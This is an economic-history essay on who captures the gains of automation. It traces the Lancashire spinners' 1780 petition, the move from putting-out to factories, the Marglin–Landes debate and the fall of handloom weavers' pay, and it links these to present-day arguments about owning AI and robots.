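# Who captures the value of automation: ownership of machines, the weavers and factory owners, and the sharing of gains from AI

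## The argument and the ideas it uses

Automation means giving machines work that people used to do. A long-running argument holds that whoever owns and controls the productive tools takes most of what they add, and gains power over the people who depend on them. People now apply this argument to artificial intelligence, but it goes back to the first cotton factories. Cotton spinners from Lancashire put a version of it to a House of Commons committee, which reported in 1780. Their trade had two new kinds of machine. A family could work the small spinning jenny by hand in a cottage, while the "patent machines" of the manufacturer Richard Arkwright needed water or horses to drive them and a factory to house them. The spinners told the committee that the jennies were "in the Hands of the Poor" and the patent machines "generally in the Hands of the Rich". *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*,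 by the economists Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), takes the quotation from the historians J. L. and Barbara Hammond, who thought it marked "the rise of the new order of capitalism".

In the autumn of 1779, several thousand people smashed machines in Lancashire, including those in one of Arkwright's factories. A public meeting at Wigan calmed them by promising to lay their grievances before Parliament. Daniels, in *The early English cotton industry* (1920), examines the resulting petition and the evidence from both sides. The petitioners called the patent machines a monopoly for the benefit of patentees and proprietors. Their witnesses said that a woman with a single spindle had earned 10 to 15 pence a day sixteen years before and now earned 3 to 5, and that weekly earnings on a jenny of twenty-four spindles had dropped from 8 or 9 shillings to between 4 and 6 (a shilling was 12 pence). Witnesses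 for the machines more or less accepted the figure for the single spindle, but they put earnings on the jenny at 2 shillings or more a day, which over a six-day week is at least double the petitioners' figure. They added that the number of looms had trebled in ten years and that weavers' wages had risen, and the House sided with the machines' defenders.

Daniels thinks the House had no other reasonable course. He calls the petition one-sided, sees in it hostility to Arkwright's patent from people who were not workers, and blames most of the distress on the American war, which had closed export markets. He is probably right about the war, since the petitioners complained of it themselves. But the slump can only explain why pay was low in 1780, not the lasting part of the complaint, which was about who would own the machines once trade recovered.

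### The steps, and how each can fail

In general form the argument runs as follows.

1. A new tool replaces a skill that workers used to sell.
2. The tool is costly, or the law protects it, so few people own one.
3. The owners take the gain.
4. The gain buys them control over work and over politics.
5. Market forces do not reverse this, so redistribution must come from outside the market.

Any of these can be false while the others are true, and the early cotton industry had examples of several failures.

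Some machines do not replace skill. Chapman (1904) writes in *Lancashire Cotton Industry* that the spinning jenny "simply multiplied human hands", and the larger models needed a strong and practised spinner. Arkwright's water frame did work that had required skill, and unskilled adults and children could tend it. But Chapman doubts that it displaced many skilled cotton spinners, because it mostly made warp, the lengthwise thread in cloth, for which weavers had previously used linen or wool.

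Restricted ownership can also break down. James Hargreaves patented the jenny in 1770, but no court ever upheld the patent and people used the machine freely. Arkwright had more success with his patents for a while, but rival manufacturers fought him through three trials, and in November 1785 the judges cancelled his second patent. The first had already expired. Daniels shows that this would have done little for a poor spinner. Arkwright said that he and his partners had spent more than £12,000 on machinery and buildings before they saw any profit, and spinners still needed capital after the patent was gone, so ownership spread from one rich man and his licensees to a larger number of men with capital.

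A separate question is whether the owners keep the gain. *James Ogden on the introduction of machines into the Manchester cotton industry* (1783), written three years after the petition, describes children of nine to twelve working the early twelve-spindle machines more deftly than adults could, which "brought plenty into families". This gain to the household is what the ownership argument predicts, because these were small machines owned by country people. The weavers' rising wages are harder to explain this way. Weavers had no stake in Arkwright's factories but gained from them because cheap yarn made their own work more valuable. Ogden adds that the machines freed weavers from the "insolence of spinners", who had been able to push them around when yarn was scarce, even with no factory involved.

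Factory owners gained control over work before they gained political influence. According to Acemoglu and Johnson, putting machines in factories let owners immediately decide who could use them and under what conditions. But fewer than one British man in ten could vote before 1832, and landowners dominated the political system. In 1782 Arkwright, by then wealthy, asked Parliament to extend his patent rights to the end of 1789. Manchester's manufacturers petitioned against him and Parliament did nothing, so other wealthy interests, rather than democratic restraint, had stopped him.

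The need for redistribution from outside depends on whether the market passes gains on to workers, and how long it takes. The economist Herbert Simon argued in 1965 that workers gain from labour-saving technology as long as their numbers are harder to expand than the stock of capital (the machines, buildings and other durable things used in production, and the wealth invested in them). Workers then become scarce relative to machines, and their pay rises. Over the long run, real wages have risen while the return on capital has stayed roughly flat, as Simon's model implies. But his model treats all workers as alike and leaves out who owns the machines.

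### From the spinners to the robots

By 1818 the cotton workers' complaint had changed. The spinners of 1780 had wanted protection for the machines they had, but a spinner writing in the radical journal *Black Dwarf* in September 1818 described the loss of any chance to own one that could compete. He remembered "little masters" who with a small capital could buy a few machines and employ a few hands, and wrote that steam had put them out of business. Songs from the Age of Steam's *Note 070.2* reproduces the passage. In 1821 the economist David Ricardo, until then an optimist about machinery, conceded that it could harm workers.

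In *Capital Volume One* (1867), Karl Marx based a theory of the economy on ownership. He argued that capitalism requires owners of the means of production (the tools, materials and land that work requires) to meet in the market with workers who own none of these and so must sell their labour. He rejected the claim that the owners had gained their position through thrift, and pointed to conquest, robbery and the driving of peasants off the land. Machinery deepens the separation between the two groups, in his view, because a machine that takes over the tool also replaces the worker's skill in handling it, leaving a job that almost anyone can learn. Marx quotes employers telling their workers that six months' training could produce a replacement. In his account, workers who are easy to replace cannot bargain, so the owner has power over them even before using any profit to buy influence.

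Marx also thought that workers needed time and experience to distinguish machinery from capital's use of it, and that until then they attacked the machines themselves. The events of 1779 and 1780 do not fit this account well. The rioters spared jennies of twenty-four spindles or fewer, and the witnesses before the committee defended small jennies while objecting to large ones. Some Lancashire spinners seem to have understood the distinction from the start.

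The modern slogan comes from *Who owns the robots rules the world*, an article by the Harvard labour economist Freeman (2014). By "robots" he means any machinery that substitutes well for human work, including AI programs. He asks readers to imagine a machine that can do their job and earn what they earn. A worker who owns the machine keeps the income and has the day free, but if somebody else owns it, the owner collects the old wages and the worker has to look for a new job at lower pay. The technology is the same in both cases, so the difference in outcome must come from ownership.

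It is a good illustration, but it assumes that the robot will keep bringing in the worker's old pay. Ownership is valuable when the thing owned is scarce. If anyone can buy the same robot, competition will push down the price of what it makes, and owning one may bring in very little.

Freeman also disagrees with the last step of the argument. He doubts that governments will tax and redistribute on the scale required, given tight budgets and ageing populations, and he expects little from weakened trade unions. He proposes that workers own capital through pension funds, mutual funds or, preferably, shares in the firms that employ them. Four years later, Freeman (2018), in *Ownership when AI robots do more of the work*, also called for sovereign wealth funds, investment funds that a state owns on behalf of its public. These would give government a role as an owner of capital rather than as a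 tax collector.

### Who can gain from a machine

A machine's gains can go to workers, to the machine's owners, to its inventor or to the people who buy the product. Inventors should be counted separately from owners because an inventor may gain little. Samuel Crompton invented the spinning mule, a better machine than either the jenny or the water frame, but died poor, while Arkwright became extremely rich from spinning. In the nineteenth century, landowners were a fifth group because they owned the land under the mills and the farmland that fed the mill towns.

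Suppose ten people in a workshop make 100 chairs a week by hand. Each chair sells for £5 more than the wood costs, so the workshop adds £500 of value a week. The workers earn £40 each, or £400 in total, and the owner keeps the other £100, just enough to make it worth staying in the chair business. The labour share, the fraction of the value added that goes to workers, is 80 per cent.

The owner then buys a machine that costs £180 a week, including repairs and the purchase price spread over its life. Five people can now make 160 chairs. The workshop is a small part of the market, so at first it sells all of them at the old price. Other workshops then buy the same machine, and the price begins to fall.

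| | By hand, £5 a chair | Machine, £5 | Machine, £4 | Machine, £3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers | 10 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Chairs a week | 100 | 160 | 160 | 160 |
| Value added | £500 | £800 | £640 | £480 |
| Wages | £400 | £200 | £200 | £200 |
| Cost of machine | none | £180 | £180 | £180 |
| Owner's ordinary income | £100 | £100 | £100 | £100 |
| Rent | £0 | £320 | £160 | £0 |
| Labour share | 80% | 25% | 31% | 42% |

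The average product of labour, output divided by the number of workers, has risen from 10 chairs to 32. Pay need not rise with it, because an employer deciding whether to hire or keep somebody looks at the marginal product, the extra output from one more worker. Suppose that in the old workshop the tenth person added 8 chairs, fewer than the average because the benches were crowded. Those 8 chairs sold for £40 in total, which was the wage. Suppose that with the machine the fifth person also adds 8 chairs, because the machine does most of the work and four people could nearly keep up with it. Output per worker has more than tripled, but the owner has no more reason than before to pay above £40. Acemoglu and Johnson note that economists usually presume that the average and marginal products rise together. Under some standard assumptions they do, but no theorem guarantees it in general, and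 automation tends to widen the gap between them.

Rent, in the economist's sense, is income above what is needed to keep a worker, machine or firm in its present use. At the old price the owner receives £320 a week of rent, but the workshop's arithmetic doesn't determine who keeps it. An inventor with a valid patent could charge up to £320 a week for a licence. If the machine ran on water, a landlord with the only suitable stream could ask for much of the same sum. The five workers might also win a good part of it, whatever their marginal product, if they could all stop work together and the owner could not easily replace them.

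Competition passes the rent to buyers through lower prices. Consumer surplus is the difference between what buyers would have paid and what they do pay, so somebody who would have paid £6 for a chair gains £1 when it costs £5 and £3 when it costs £3. Each £1 off the price moves £160 a week from the owner to the customers, and at £3 the rent has gone. The labour share rises from 25 to 42 per cent although nobody in the workshop earns more, so a rising labour share doesn't necessarily mean higher pay. Cheaper chairs help workers who buy them, but they also reduce the value of each worker's output. At £4 a chair, the 8 chairs that the fifth person adds bring in £32, so an owner paying that person £40 will want to cut the wage or the job.

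The table leaves out the five people who no longer work there. How much they lose depends on what other work they can find and what it pays.

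## How cloth-making moved from the cottage to the factory

In the cotton trade of the mid-eighteenth century, spinners and weavers mostly worked at home with their own tools, on material that belonged to a merchant. Over the next seventy years or so, factory owners came to own the tools, the material and the workplace.

### Spinning, weaving and the putting-out system

Raw cotton is a mass of short, tangled fibres. Workers cleaned it and combed it with wire-toothed cards into a loose strand called a roving. *The Industrial Revolution in Miniature* (Allen, 2007) describes how the spinner then fixed one end of the roving to a spindle, a thin rod turned by the spinning wheel, and drew her hand away to stretch the cotton. The spindle twisted the cotton to strengthen it, and she wound up the finished yarn before starting the next length. She could make only one thread at a time. A weaver then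 stretched the warp threads along a loom and passed the crosswise thread, the weft, over and under them.

Merchants organised much of this work through the putting-out system. A merchant gave cotton or yarn to people working at home and paid them for each finished piece. He owned the cotton, the yarn and the cloth throughout, while the household normally owned the wheel and the loom. Wheels were cheap, rarely valued at more than a shilling (a twentieth of a pound) in the probate inventories that Allen cites. UC Davis' *Factory Discipline* (1999), a course chapter on the organisation of work, mentions a couple of manufacturers in early eighteenth-century Lancashire who each employed more than 2,000 people across many villages. Other employers gave out work to five or ten people. Workers usually delivered their finished work and collected their pay on a Saturday, and how they spent the week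 was up to them. Langlois (2020) points out in *The Coevolution of Technology and Organisation* that the merchant benefited too, because he had little money tied up in equipment and so had few fixed costs to cover when demand fell.

Owning the tools did not make a household independent. Berg (1988), in *Will the Real Bosses Please Stand Up*, argues that putting out was a form of credit, and that workers who were free on paper to deal with anybody were often in debt to one master. In 1655, nail-makers in the West Midlands called the ironmongers who ran their trade "Egyptian Taskmasters". Berg finds the system milder in the Lancashire cotton trade of the mid-eighteenth century, where small dealers competed for cottagers' work and labour was fairly scarce. The same system was highly exploitative in the East Midlands stocking trade, which had too many workers. A household's bargaining position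 therefore depended at least as much on how many others could do the job as on who owned the equipment.

### The jenny, the water frame, the mule and the power loom

James Hargreaves, an illiterate Lancashire handloom weaver, built the spinning jenny in about 1764. A single wheel turned a row of upright spindles, while a sliding bar gripped the rovings and drew them out together. The first jennies had 12 spindles, and 24 soon became standard. Allen puts the price of a 24-spindle jenny at about 70 shillings, seventy times that of a spinning wheel. Witnesses in 1780 remembered hand spinners earning 10 to 15 pence a day before the machines came. At that rate, a jenny cost two or three months' income, which was a lot for a spinner but still possible to afford.

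Many households in the textile districts bought a jenny, while women in farming districts, who had spun by hand to add to a poor family's income, lost the work. Household ownership did not last long in cotton. By 1780 there was a jenny with 120 spindles, and models with about 80 became usual in workshops, where they made yarn more cheaply than the small ones did. Allen dates the displacement of the cottage jenny to 1790. Saylor Academy's *The First Factories* gives the price of a 40-spindle jenny in 1792 as about £6 and considers it affordable for cottagers, so the difficulty by then was competing with the larger machines, not buying a small one. Scale alone was enough to move the jenny out of the cottage, since the workshop jennies still ran on muscle and Hargreaves had no enforceable patent.

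Arkwright patented the water frame in 1769. It drew out the cotton between pairs of rollers instead of imitating the spinner's hand, and it spun continuously. Because it required a mill and a licence, almost no household could use it in practice.

Samuel Crompton's mule of 1779 combined principles from the earlier machines, according to Styles in *What was Cotton for*. Acemoglu and Johnson report that spinning 100 pounds of cotton took over 50,000 hours in the early 1700s. The mule cut this to 2,000 hours in 1780. A version with 100 spindles cut it to 1,000 hours around 1790, and power-assisted mules cut it to 300 around 1795.

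The starting figure of 50,000 hours cannot be right for all yarn. It works out at 500 hours a pound, or more than forty twelve-hour days, but Harley, in *Prices and Profits in Cotton Textiles During the Industrial Revolution*, gives the price of a pound of coarse weft yarn in 1769 as 33 pence. A spinner could not have lived on that for forty days, even if the raw cotton had been free. The figure must refer to very fine yarn, and the saving on coarse yarn must have been smaller. Harley's prices fit this reading, since the new machines lowered the price of fine yarn far more than that of coarse yarn.

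Early mules could be worked by hand, and Henry Houldsworth, a Manchester manufacturer, was running a factory of hand-worked mules in 1795. But a mule cost much more than a jenny, and the powered version was useless in a cottage. Acemoglu and Johnson write that the new spinning factories each employed several hundred people at first, and that some soon employed between 1,000 and 1,500.

Weaving changed a generation later. The handloom was cheap, easy to learn and small enough for a house, and machine-made yarn gave handloom owners more work than ever. Almost all cotton weaving in Britain was still done by hand in 1806. Cardwell and Birley, a large weaving firm whose accounts are among Harley's sources, put out work to handloom weavers from the late 1770s into the 1810s, so a merchant could do good business for decades by buying factory yarn and sending it to cottages.

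The power loom, driven by water or steam, slowly ended this arrangement. Britain had about 2,400 power looms in 1813, 14,150 in 1820 and at least 100,000 by 1833, with the fastest growth in 1824 and 1825. The slow start makes sense because in the first decade of the century a power loom worked hardly faster than a handloom. By the mid-1820s, according to figures that Acemoglu and Johnson take from the historian David Landes, a boy minding two power looms could produce up to fifteen times as much as a weaver at home, so each loom could do the work of as many as 7½ handlooms. At that rate, 100,000 power looms could do the work of 750,000 handlooms, about three times the number of handloom weavers in the country. That is an upper limit, because not every loom was among the best. A power loom was of no use to a household without a source of power to drive it.

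### How ownership concentrated

Water wheels and steam engines brought machines together because one wheel or engine could drive many of them and was far too big for a cottage. This explains why people had to work near each other, but not why one person had to own everything. Cutlery grinders in Sheffield rented a place at a powered grinding wheel and otherwise worked as they pleased. They did so until at least the 1890s. In the West Riding of Yorkshire, independent woollen clothiers set up co-operative "company mills", and Berg says these small producers were not broken until the last quarter of the nineteenth century. Silk weavers in Coventry had cottage factories. Langlois thinks such cases show that central power and putting out could coexist, though only barely.

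Arkwright's patents were short-lived, but they may have had a large effect on the industry. His original water frame was a small machine turned by a handle. The historian R. L. Hills, quoted by Berg, reports that a replica in London's Science Museum spins beautifully, and argues that cottagers could have used the frame as they used the jenny. But if they had, anyone could have copied it in private. Arkwright and his partners licensed it only in units of a thousand spindles, which made sense only in a water-powered mill. By the time the courts ended the patents in 1785, people no longer thought of the frame as a small machine.

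Hills admits that he is guessing at the motive. His argument also assumes that cottage frames could have competed, and a machine that spins well in a museum may still produce yarn at too high a cost. The jenny is a fair comparison because anyone could copy it, and it still moved out of cottages within about 25 years. The licences probably concentrated ownership of roller spinning sooner, but they are unlikely to have been the only cause.

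Hargreaves, the inventor of the spinning jenny, depended on Robert Peel, a farmer and putting-out merchant. Allen calls Peel his "venture capitalist" and says Peel housed him while he perfected the jenny. Berg, however, writes that Hargreaves was one of Peel's outworkers. In her account, Peel noticed that the household was producing more and better yarn, got the secret out of Hargreaves and insisted on making it public. In both accounts, the merchant with money and materials was in a stronger position than the man who had the machine.

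The industry was still open to more than a few rich families, though. Harley disputes some historians' argument that the factory system spread slowly because mill owners could not borrow and had to finance growth from their own profits. Yarn prices fell sharply from the mid-1780s, so new producers must have been entering quickly, and the accounts of three firms show no exceptional profits after that. All three firms were successful, so if anything their accounts should overstate what the average owner made. Men with limited capital often started with jennies, which were cheaper than mules or water frames. They were probably much like the "little masters" whom the spinner of 1818 remembered. Once small jennies could no longer compete, the cheapest way into ownership was gone, though men with more money could still enter.

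The owner of the building could also come to own the machines in it. In the stocking trade, workers who could not afford a knitting frame rented one, often along with space in the owner's shop. According to the UC Davis chapter, an owner in the 1840s would rent out a frame worth 120 shillings for a shilling a week, a gross return of about 43 per cent a year. But the rent was the same whether the knitters worked fast or slowly, so they came and went as they liked, and the owner had little say over their work.

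For this reason Langlois defines a factory by the owner's supervision of the work, rather than by its size or engine. In the putting-out system, the merchant inspected the product, while the head of the household usually supervised the work, which was done mainly by his own family. When the work moved to the factory, the owner took over that authority.

Langlois also discusses the economist Axel Leijonhufvud's argument for putting all the machines under one owner. Suppose that cloth passes through ten workers in sequence and each owns one of the ten machines. Any of them can demand a larger share of the earnings by threatening to remove their machine and stop production. If one person owns all ten, that threat disappears, although the workers can still strike together. This reason for single ownership doesn't depend on how well the machines work. It does not explain supervision, because the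 owner could still pay by the piece and leave the workers alone.

### Marglin and Landes on why factories won

In *What Do Bosses Do?*, the radical American economist Stephen Marglin (1974) argued that the whole point of the factory was supervision. In his account, capitalists took control away from workers in two steps. Under putting out, they split the work into small tasks and kept to themselves the knowledge of where to buy materials and sell the product, so that no worker could do without them. They then moved workers into factories to control their hours and effort. Marglin attributed the factory's success to "the substitution of capitalists' for workers' control of the production process", in a passage that Berg quotes.

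Marglin's argument depends on what counts as efficiency. A method is technically superior if it yields more from the same inputs, including the same amount of labour. A factory that gets people to work longer and harder also produces more cloth per worker, but it uses more labour. Marglin thought the early factories outcompeted cottages by getting more work out of people, and his best evidence was that jenny spinners and handloom weavers used much the same equipment in both places. In *Knowledge and Power*, Marglin (1984) summed up his claim as one about control rather than about efficiency gains that the whole population shared more or less equally.

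Landes replied in 1986 that factories won because they made things for less. He accepted that owners wanted more control over the work, but argued that cottage labour was so cheap that only powered machinery could undercut it. What made the factory succeed, he wrote, was "not the wish, but the muscle". He also argued that dividing labour saved money, since an employer who splits up a job need not pay a skilled man to do the easy parts. Berg reproduces an eighteenth-century description of button-making in Birmingham that shows how this worked. A man stamped the buttons while a child put each one in place and took it away, and together they made at least twice as many as the man could alone. The man earned 14 to 18 pence a day and the child a penny or two.

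The saving was real, but Berg notes that it came partly from paying almost nothing to workers whose nimble fingers employers badly wanted. Some of the lower costs Landes describes therefore came from low pay rather than better technique.

If control was enough, factories without powered machines should have beaten the cottages. According to the UC Davis chapter, owners tried factory organisation in handloom weaving of cotton and silk and in hand-frame knitting, and it failed in each case until powered machines arrived. Houldsworth's career fits this pattern. In his hand-spinning factory of 1795, the spinners did little on Monday and Tuesday and made up for it later in the week, but by 1816 his powered mills in Scotland kept a strict 75-hour week. This evidence strongly favours Landes's explanation on the timing of the move to factories.

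Wage data support Marglin more strongly. Early nineteenth-century factories paid about 17 per cent more per unit of output than home workers earned using the same techniques, but about 60 per cent more per week, so a factory worker must have produced roughly a third more each week. Owners were getting more work out of people, as Marglin said, and not only more out of machines. Clark (1994), in *Factory Discipline*, also concludes that discipline succeeded mainly by increasing effort. The usual alternative explanation, that a mill needs everybody present at the same time, is weak. The UC Davis chapter estimates that letting weavers keep loose hours would have cost a typical mill about 3 per cent of its wage bill, much less than the extra it paid them to accept the rules.

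The cost of the machines connects the two findings. Suppose a loom costs its owner 12 shillings a week whether anyone uses it or not. If the weaver makes 12 pieces, the loom adds a shilling to the cost of each. If the weaver makes a third more, 16 pieces, it adds only 9 pence to each, and the owner can use the saving to pay extra for obedience. A spinning wheel worth a shilling offers almost no such saving. Houldsworth gave much the same reason, saying that steady work always mattered, but mattered less when a spinner used so little capital. Nineteenth-century potteries are a good test of this explanation. A piece of earthenware went through some 29 stages, more than enough to need coordination, but most of the work was done by hand with cheap equipment, and potters set their own hours into the twentieth century.

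Expensive machines therefore made it worthwhile to spend money on controlling workers, which in turn raised the return on the machines. Langlois thinks the explanation based on efficient technology is closest to the truth, but he argues that the market grew first, because only large and steady sales could justify the machines' high fixed costs.

Berg is less willing to side with Landes, who wrote as if the machines were irresistible and met almost no opposition. She points out that crowds wrecked jennies in 1767 and 1769, and that after the riots of 1779 Arkwright's supporters defended his mill at Cromford with cannon. She also asks why, if the machines were better, England had about 20,000 jennies on the eve of the French Revolution and France fewer than 900. Allen attributes the difference to wages, which were up to two and a half times as high in England relative to the cost of capital.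 The jenny saved labour by using more capital, so it was profitable only where labour was expensive. Landes could therefore be right about costs in Lancashire even if the machine was not superior everywhere.

None of this fully explains why the workers did not rent the machines and keep their freedom. Lack of credit can explain why weavers didn't build mills, but not why mill owners so seldom rented out the looms. An owner could have charged a weekly rent for each loom, as the Sheffield owners did for their grinding wheels, and a weaver paying that rent would have had a strong reason to work hard. The UC Davis chapter calls this a puzzle and speculates that workers could not make themselves put in the hours, so they in effect hired an employer to force them.

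## What happened to the handloom weavers

Most handloom weavers owned their looms, and for about twenty years they prospered because of spinning machines that other people owned. Then their pay collapsed. Most of the fall came before there were enough power looms to have caused it, though writers on automation often blame the power loom.

### The boom of 1780 to 1800

With plenty of cheap machine-spun yarn and no machine to weave it, merchants competed for weavers and pay rose. William Radcliffe, who came from a weaving family, recalled in 1828 that a father earned 8 to 10.5 shillings a week at his loom in 1770. Between 1788 and 1803, which he called the golden age of the trade, whole families earned 40 to 120 shillings a week. According to the excerpt of his memoir in the Modern History Sourcebook, when the old loom-shops were full, people added windows to barns and cart-houses and put looms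 there, then built new cottages.

Radcliffe was writing a generation later, and his totals cover families with several people at work. Harley offers a check from merchants' prices. He subtracts the price of the yarn in a standard piece of cloth from the price of the cloth, which leaves a margin to pay the weaver and the merchant who organised the work. Adjusted for the cost of living, this margin rose from 6.1 shillings in the early 1780s to 10.9 in the late 1790s. That is a large increase, but Radcliffe's claim of a fivefold rise in the price of labour looks exaggerated in comparison.

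The boom was also uneven. Chapman, in *Lancashire Cotton Industry*, describes muslin weavers who delivered their work in top boots and ruffled shirts, and who objected to other tradesmen using their rooms in the pub. But an Oldham diarist wrote in August 1793 that weavers of fustian, a coarse heavy cloth, could hardly earn the common necessaries of life. Chapman thinks fashion had moved to finer cloth, while coarse weaving attracted anybody who had failed at the delicate work, because it took little skill and was quick to learn.

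Much of the weavers' good pay was economic rent, and it was unprotected because looms were cheap and no patent or effective guild kept newcomers out. The number of handloom weavers in Britain rose from 108,000 in 1788 to 164,000 by 1801.

### How far pay fell

The statistician George Henry Wood compiled the standard wage figures in 1910, and Acemoglu and Johnson use his series. An average handloom weaver earned 240 old pence (20 shillings) a week in 1806, 99 pence in 1820 and 75 pence in 1830. Cotton factory workers earned about 120 pence a week from 1806 to 1820, so weavers went from earning twice as much as factory workers to earning a fifth less. Consumer prices in the early 1820s were about 10 per cent higher than at the start of the century, so weavers' real wages fell slightly more than these figures show. Acemoglu and Johnson estimate that real wages by then were about a quarter of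 their golden-age peak.

In 1835 a Commons committee calculated that a weaver's weekly income bought an average of 281 pounds of provisions in 1797–1804 and only 103 pounds in 1818–25 (Chapman's reprint has 108). In the first period the income was 26s 8d, which could buy 100 pounds of flour, or 142 of oatmeal, or 826 of potatoes, or 55 of meat, and the committee averaged these four amounts. Potatoes make up nearly three-quarters of their total. The comparison over time is still useful, but the 281 pounds are easily misunderstood. A speech in Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, gives the figure as 281 pounds of flour, almost three times what the weaver could have bought.

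The earnings figures also have weaknesses, because merchants paid by the piece. A weaver's income depended on speed, hours and the type of cloth, and rates differed from town to town. Hours almost certainly grew as rates fell. By reputation, golden-age weavers worked four days a week, while those of the 1830s worked six days of 14 to 16 hours. If so, pay per hour fell even further than pay per week. Chapman mentions complaints that merchants also handed out longer warps for the same money. But small improvements to the handloom must have let weavers produce somewhat more.

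Average wages also hide how much better some weavers did. Government commissioners who investigated the trade in 1839 found that men whose work needed both strength and skill, or unusual skill, still earned 20 to 28 shillings a week, while the worst paid earned 5 or 6.

Much of the evidence comes from weavers petitioning Parliament for help and from their witnesses, who had a reason to describe the worst cases. In April 1833 John Fielden, an employer who campaigned for a minimum wage, presented a petition from the Lancashire township of Padiham. According to Hansard, visitors had called on 1,381 people there, and all but four of those able to work had full employment, yet their wages averaged only about 1s 9d a head per week. That would be under 11 shillings for a household of six. Wood's figures for a family of the same size near Colne, also in east Lancashire, show 12 shillings in 1833,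 down from 52 in 1814. The petitioners may have exaggerated, but not by much. Acemoglu and Johnson note that the historians J. L. and Barbara Hammond found similar accounts from observers with no sympathy for the weavers. Weavers' earnings clearly fell, though the size of the fall is uncertain and varied a great deal by cloth and district.

### What the power loom can explain

In the popular version of the story, the power loom spread through Britain between 1800 and 1820, and weavers' wages collapsed as a result. This version appears in *What can the early Industrial Revolution teach us about technology and work*, the MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative's May 2026 summary of Acemoglu and Johnson's research. Acemoglu and Johnson tell the story in much the same way, although their own employment figures fit it badly. The table shows those figures, which also come from Wood, alongside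 Harley's margin.

| Period | Margin per cloth, adjusted for prices | Handloom weavers | Factory weavers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1786–90 | 6.8s | 108,000 (1788) | no large-scale employment |
| 1791–95 | 9.0s | no figure | no figure |
| 1796–1800 | 10.9s | no figure | no figure |
| 1801–05 | 8.6s | 164,000 (1801) | no figure |
| 1806–10 | 5.0s | 184,000 (1806) | few |
| 1811–15 | 10.1s | 212,000 (1813) | 3,000 (1813) |
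| 1816–20 | 7.9s | 240,000 (1820) | 11,000 (1820) |
| 1821–25 | 6.8s | 240,000 (1825) | 49,000 (1825) |
| 1826–30 | 4.5s | 240,000 (1831) | 56,000 (1831) |

The counts of handloom weavers are estimates, and the steady figure of 240,000 is suspicious, but nobody disputes that pay fell before power weaving became common. Chapman reprints a series from an 1808 parliamentary report in which the average payment for a piece of weaving falls from £5 in September 1802 to £2 5s in March 1808. Hardly anyone in Britain was weaving by power during those years.

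Wood's average for the whole cotton industry implies that handloom weavers were earning roughly 165 pence a week by 1815, so about half of the fall in their earnings between 1806 and 1820 had already happened. Even if all 2,400 power looms of 1813 had matched the best rate of the mid-1820s, they would have replaced 18,000 of the 212,000 weavers. The looms were much slower than that, so the true number must have been far smaller.

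Weavers' pay fell while tens of thousands of people joined the trade, which happens when the supply of workers grows faster than the demand for them. This is also hard to reconcile with the popular version, because if machines had been taking the weavers' work, their numbers should have dropped along with their pay. In Harley's explanation of the decline after 1800, high pay drew people in from other traditional work until the advantage had gone. Thompson (1963), in *The Making of the English Working Class*, describes trades of this kind as overstocked. Mill owners needed a stable and experienced workforce and had some reason to treat it decently, but a merchant putting out work to cottages could always find another worker.

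The other cause Harley gives is the war with France. Napoleon closed much of the Continent to British goods, and Britain's own Orders in Council, which restricted trade with France and its allies, cut exports further. The margin on a piece of cloth fell to 5 shillings in 1806–10. In a handbill of May 1808, weavers at Royton, near Manchester, told other weavers that the war was the cause of their distress and that only peace would remove it. The National Archives' *Why did the Luddites protest?* reproduces the handbill.

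When the Continental markets reopened after 1812, the margin doubled to about 10 shillings, close to its golden-age level, but weavers still earned less in 1815 than in 1806. Merchants seem to have kept most of the increase, which they could do because so many people wanted work. Chapman also objects to blaming the war, since the weavers' depression got worse after it ended in 1815. Harley points to a new problem in those years, the falling prices that followed Britain's return to the gold standard.

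Factory workers lived through the same war, bad harvests and deflation as the handloom weavers, but their money wages hardly moved. The lasting damage to the weavers must therefore have come from something specific to handloom weaving, which points to overcrowding more than to the state of trade.

William Cunningham, an early economic historian, also thought the distress of the war years had nothing to do with machinery. In *The Industrial Revolution*, he argued that low pay delayed the power loom, since a manufacturer who could get cloth woven by hand for so little had no good reason to buy expensive machines. If he is right, the popular story that power looms caused the weavers' low pay has cause and effect partly reversed.

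The dates allow a rough estimate of how much of the fall the power loom caused, though Harley gives no percentages. About 45 per cent of the fall from 240 pence in 1806 to 75 in 1830 had come by 1815, and power looms can explain almost none of that. Another 40 per cent came between 1815 and 1820. Power looms probably contributed, but handloom weavers still outnumbered factory weavers by more than twenty to one in 1820, so overcrowding and the post-war slump look like the larger causes. The last 15 per cent came in the 1820s, when power looms were spreading fast and were probably the main cause, though a severe depression from 1825 to 1827 also pushed pay down. By this estimate, the power loom accounts for between a seventh and a half of the fall to 1830, and probably for less than a third.

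The power loom does explain why the weavers never recovered. Pay in an overcrowded trade normally recovers as people leave or stop joining. But by the mid-1820s power looms were cutting into the margin even in normal years, and in 1826–30 it dropped well below its 1780s level. The number of handloom weavers began to fall after 1831, to 135,000 in 1839 and 3,000 in 1862. The historian Duncan Bythell writes in *The labour force*, a chapter of his book on the weavers, that they had effectively vanished by the late 1840s. That is slightly early, since Wood still counts 53,000 in 1847.

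Machinery also caused the overcrowding indirectly. Spinning machines created the boom that drew people to the loom, and many of the newcomers were hand spinners who had lost their work to the machines. Owning a loom did not protect the weavers, because anyone else could get one.

### Why weavers stayed at the loom

Factory workers were earning more than handloom weavers by 1820, yet few weavers moved to the factories. The simplest explanation is that there were not enough jobs. Cotton factories added about 36,000 workers between 1806 and 1820, in spinning and weaving together, while the number of handloom weavers grew by 56,000. Farming was not an alternative either, because enclosure had reduced the common land available. As late as 1833, according to Thompson, Britain's 213,000 cotton handloom weavers outnumbered all the adults in its cotton, wool and silk mills.

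The factory jobs that did exist mostly went to people other than the handloom weavers. Chapman reports that the first power-loom weavers in England and Scotland were nearly all women, with children to help them. In 1824 the only men a weaving factory usually employed were the dressers, who prepared the warp. Employers could pay women and children less and found them easier to control. A weaver's daughter might therefore work in the factory that had undercut her father, while he kept weaving at home.

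Many weavers also hated the idea of the factory. Landes, whom Acemoglu and Johnson quote, writes of the "obstinacy and tenacity" of men who would not trade their independence for better pay. Thompson, who is more sympathetic, writes that at home the family worked together and chose its own mealtimes, while a man who entered the mill fell in status to a servant or a "hand". Chapman thinks this attitude partly explains why the first factory weavers were women. But few weavers had the option of a factory job before the mid-1820s, so dislike of the factory cannot have been decisive for most of them until then.

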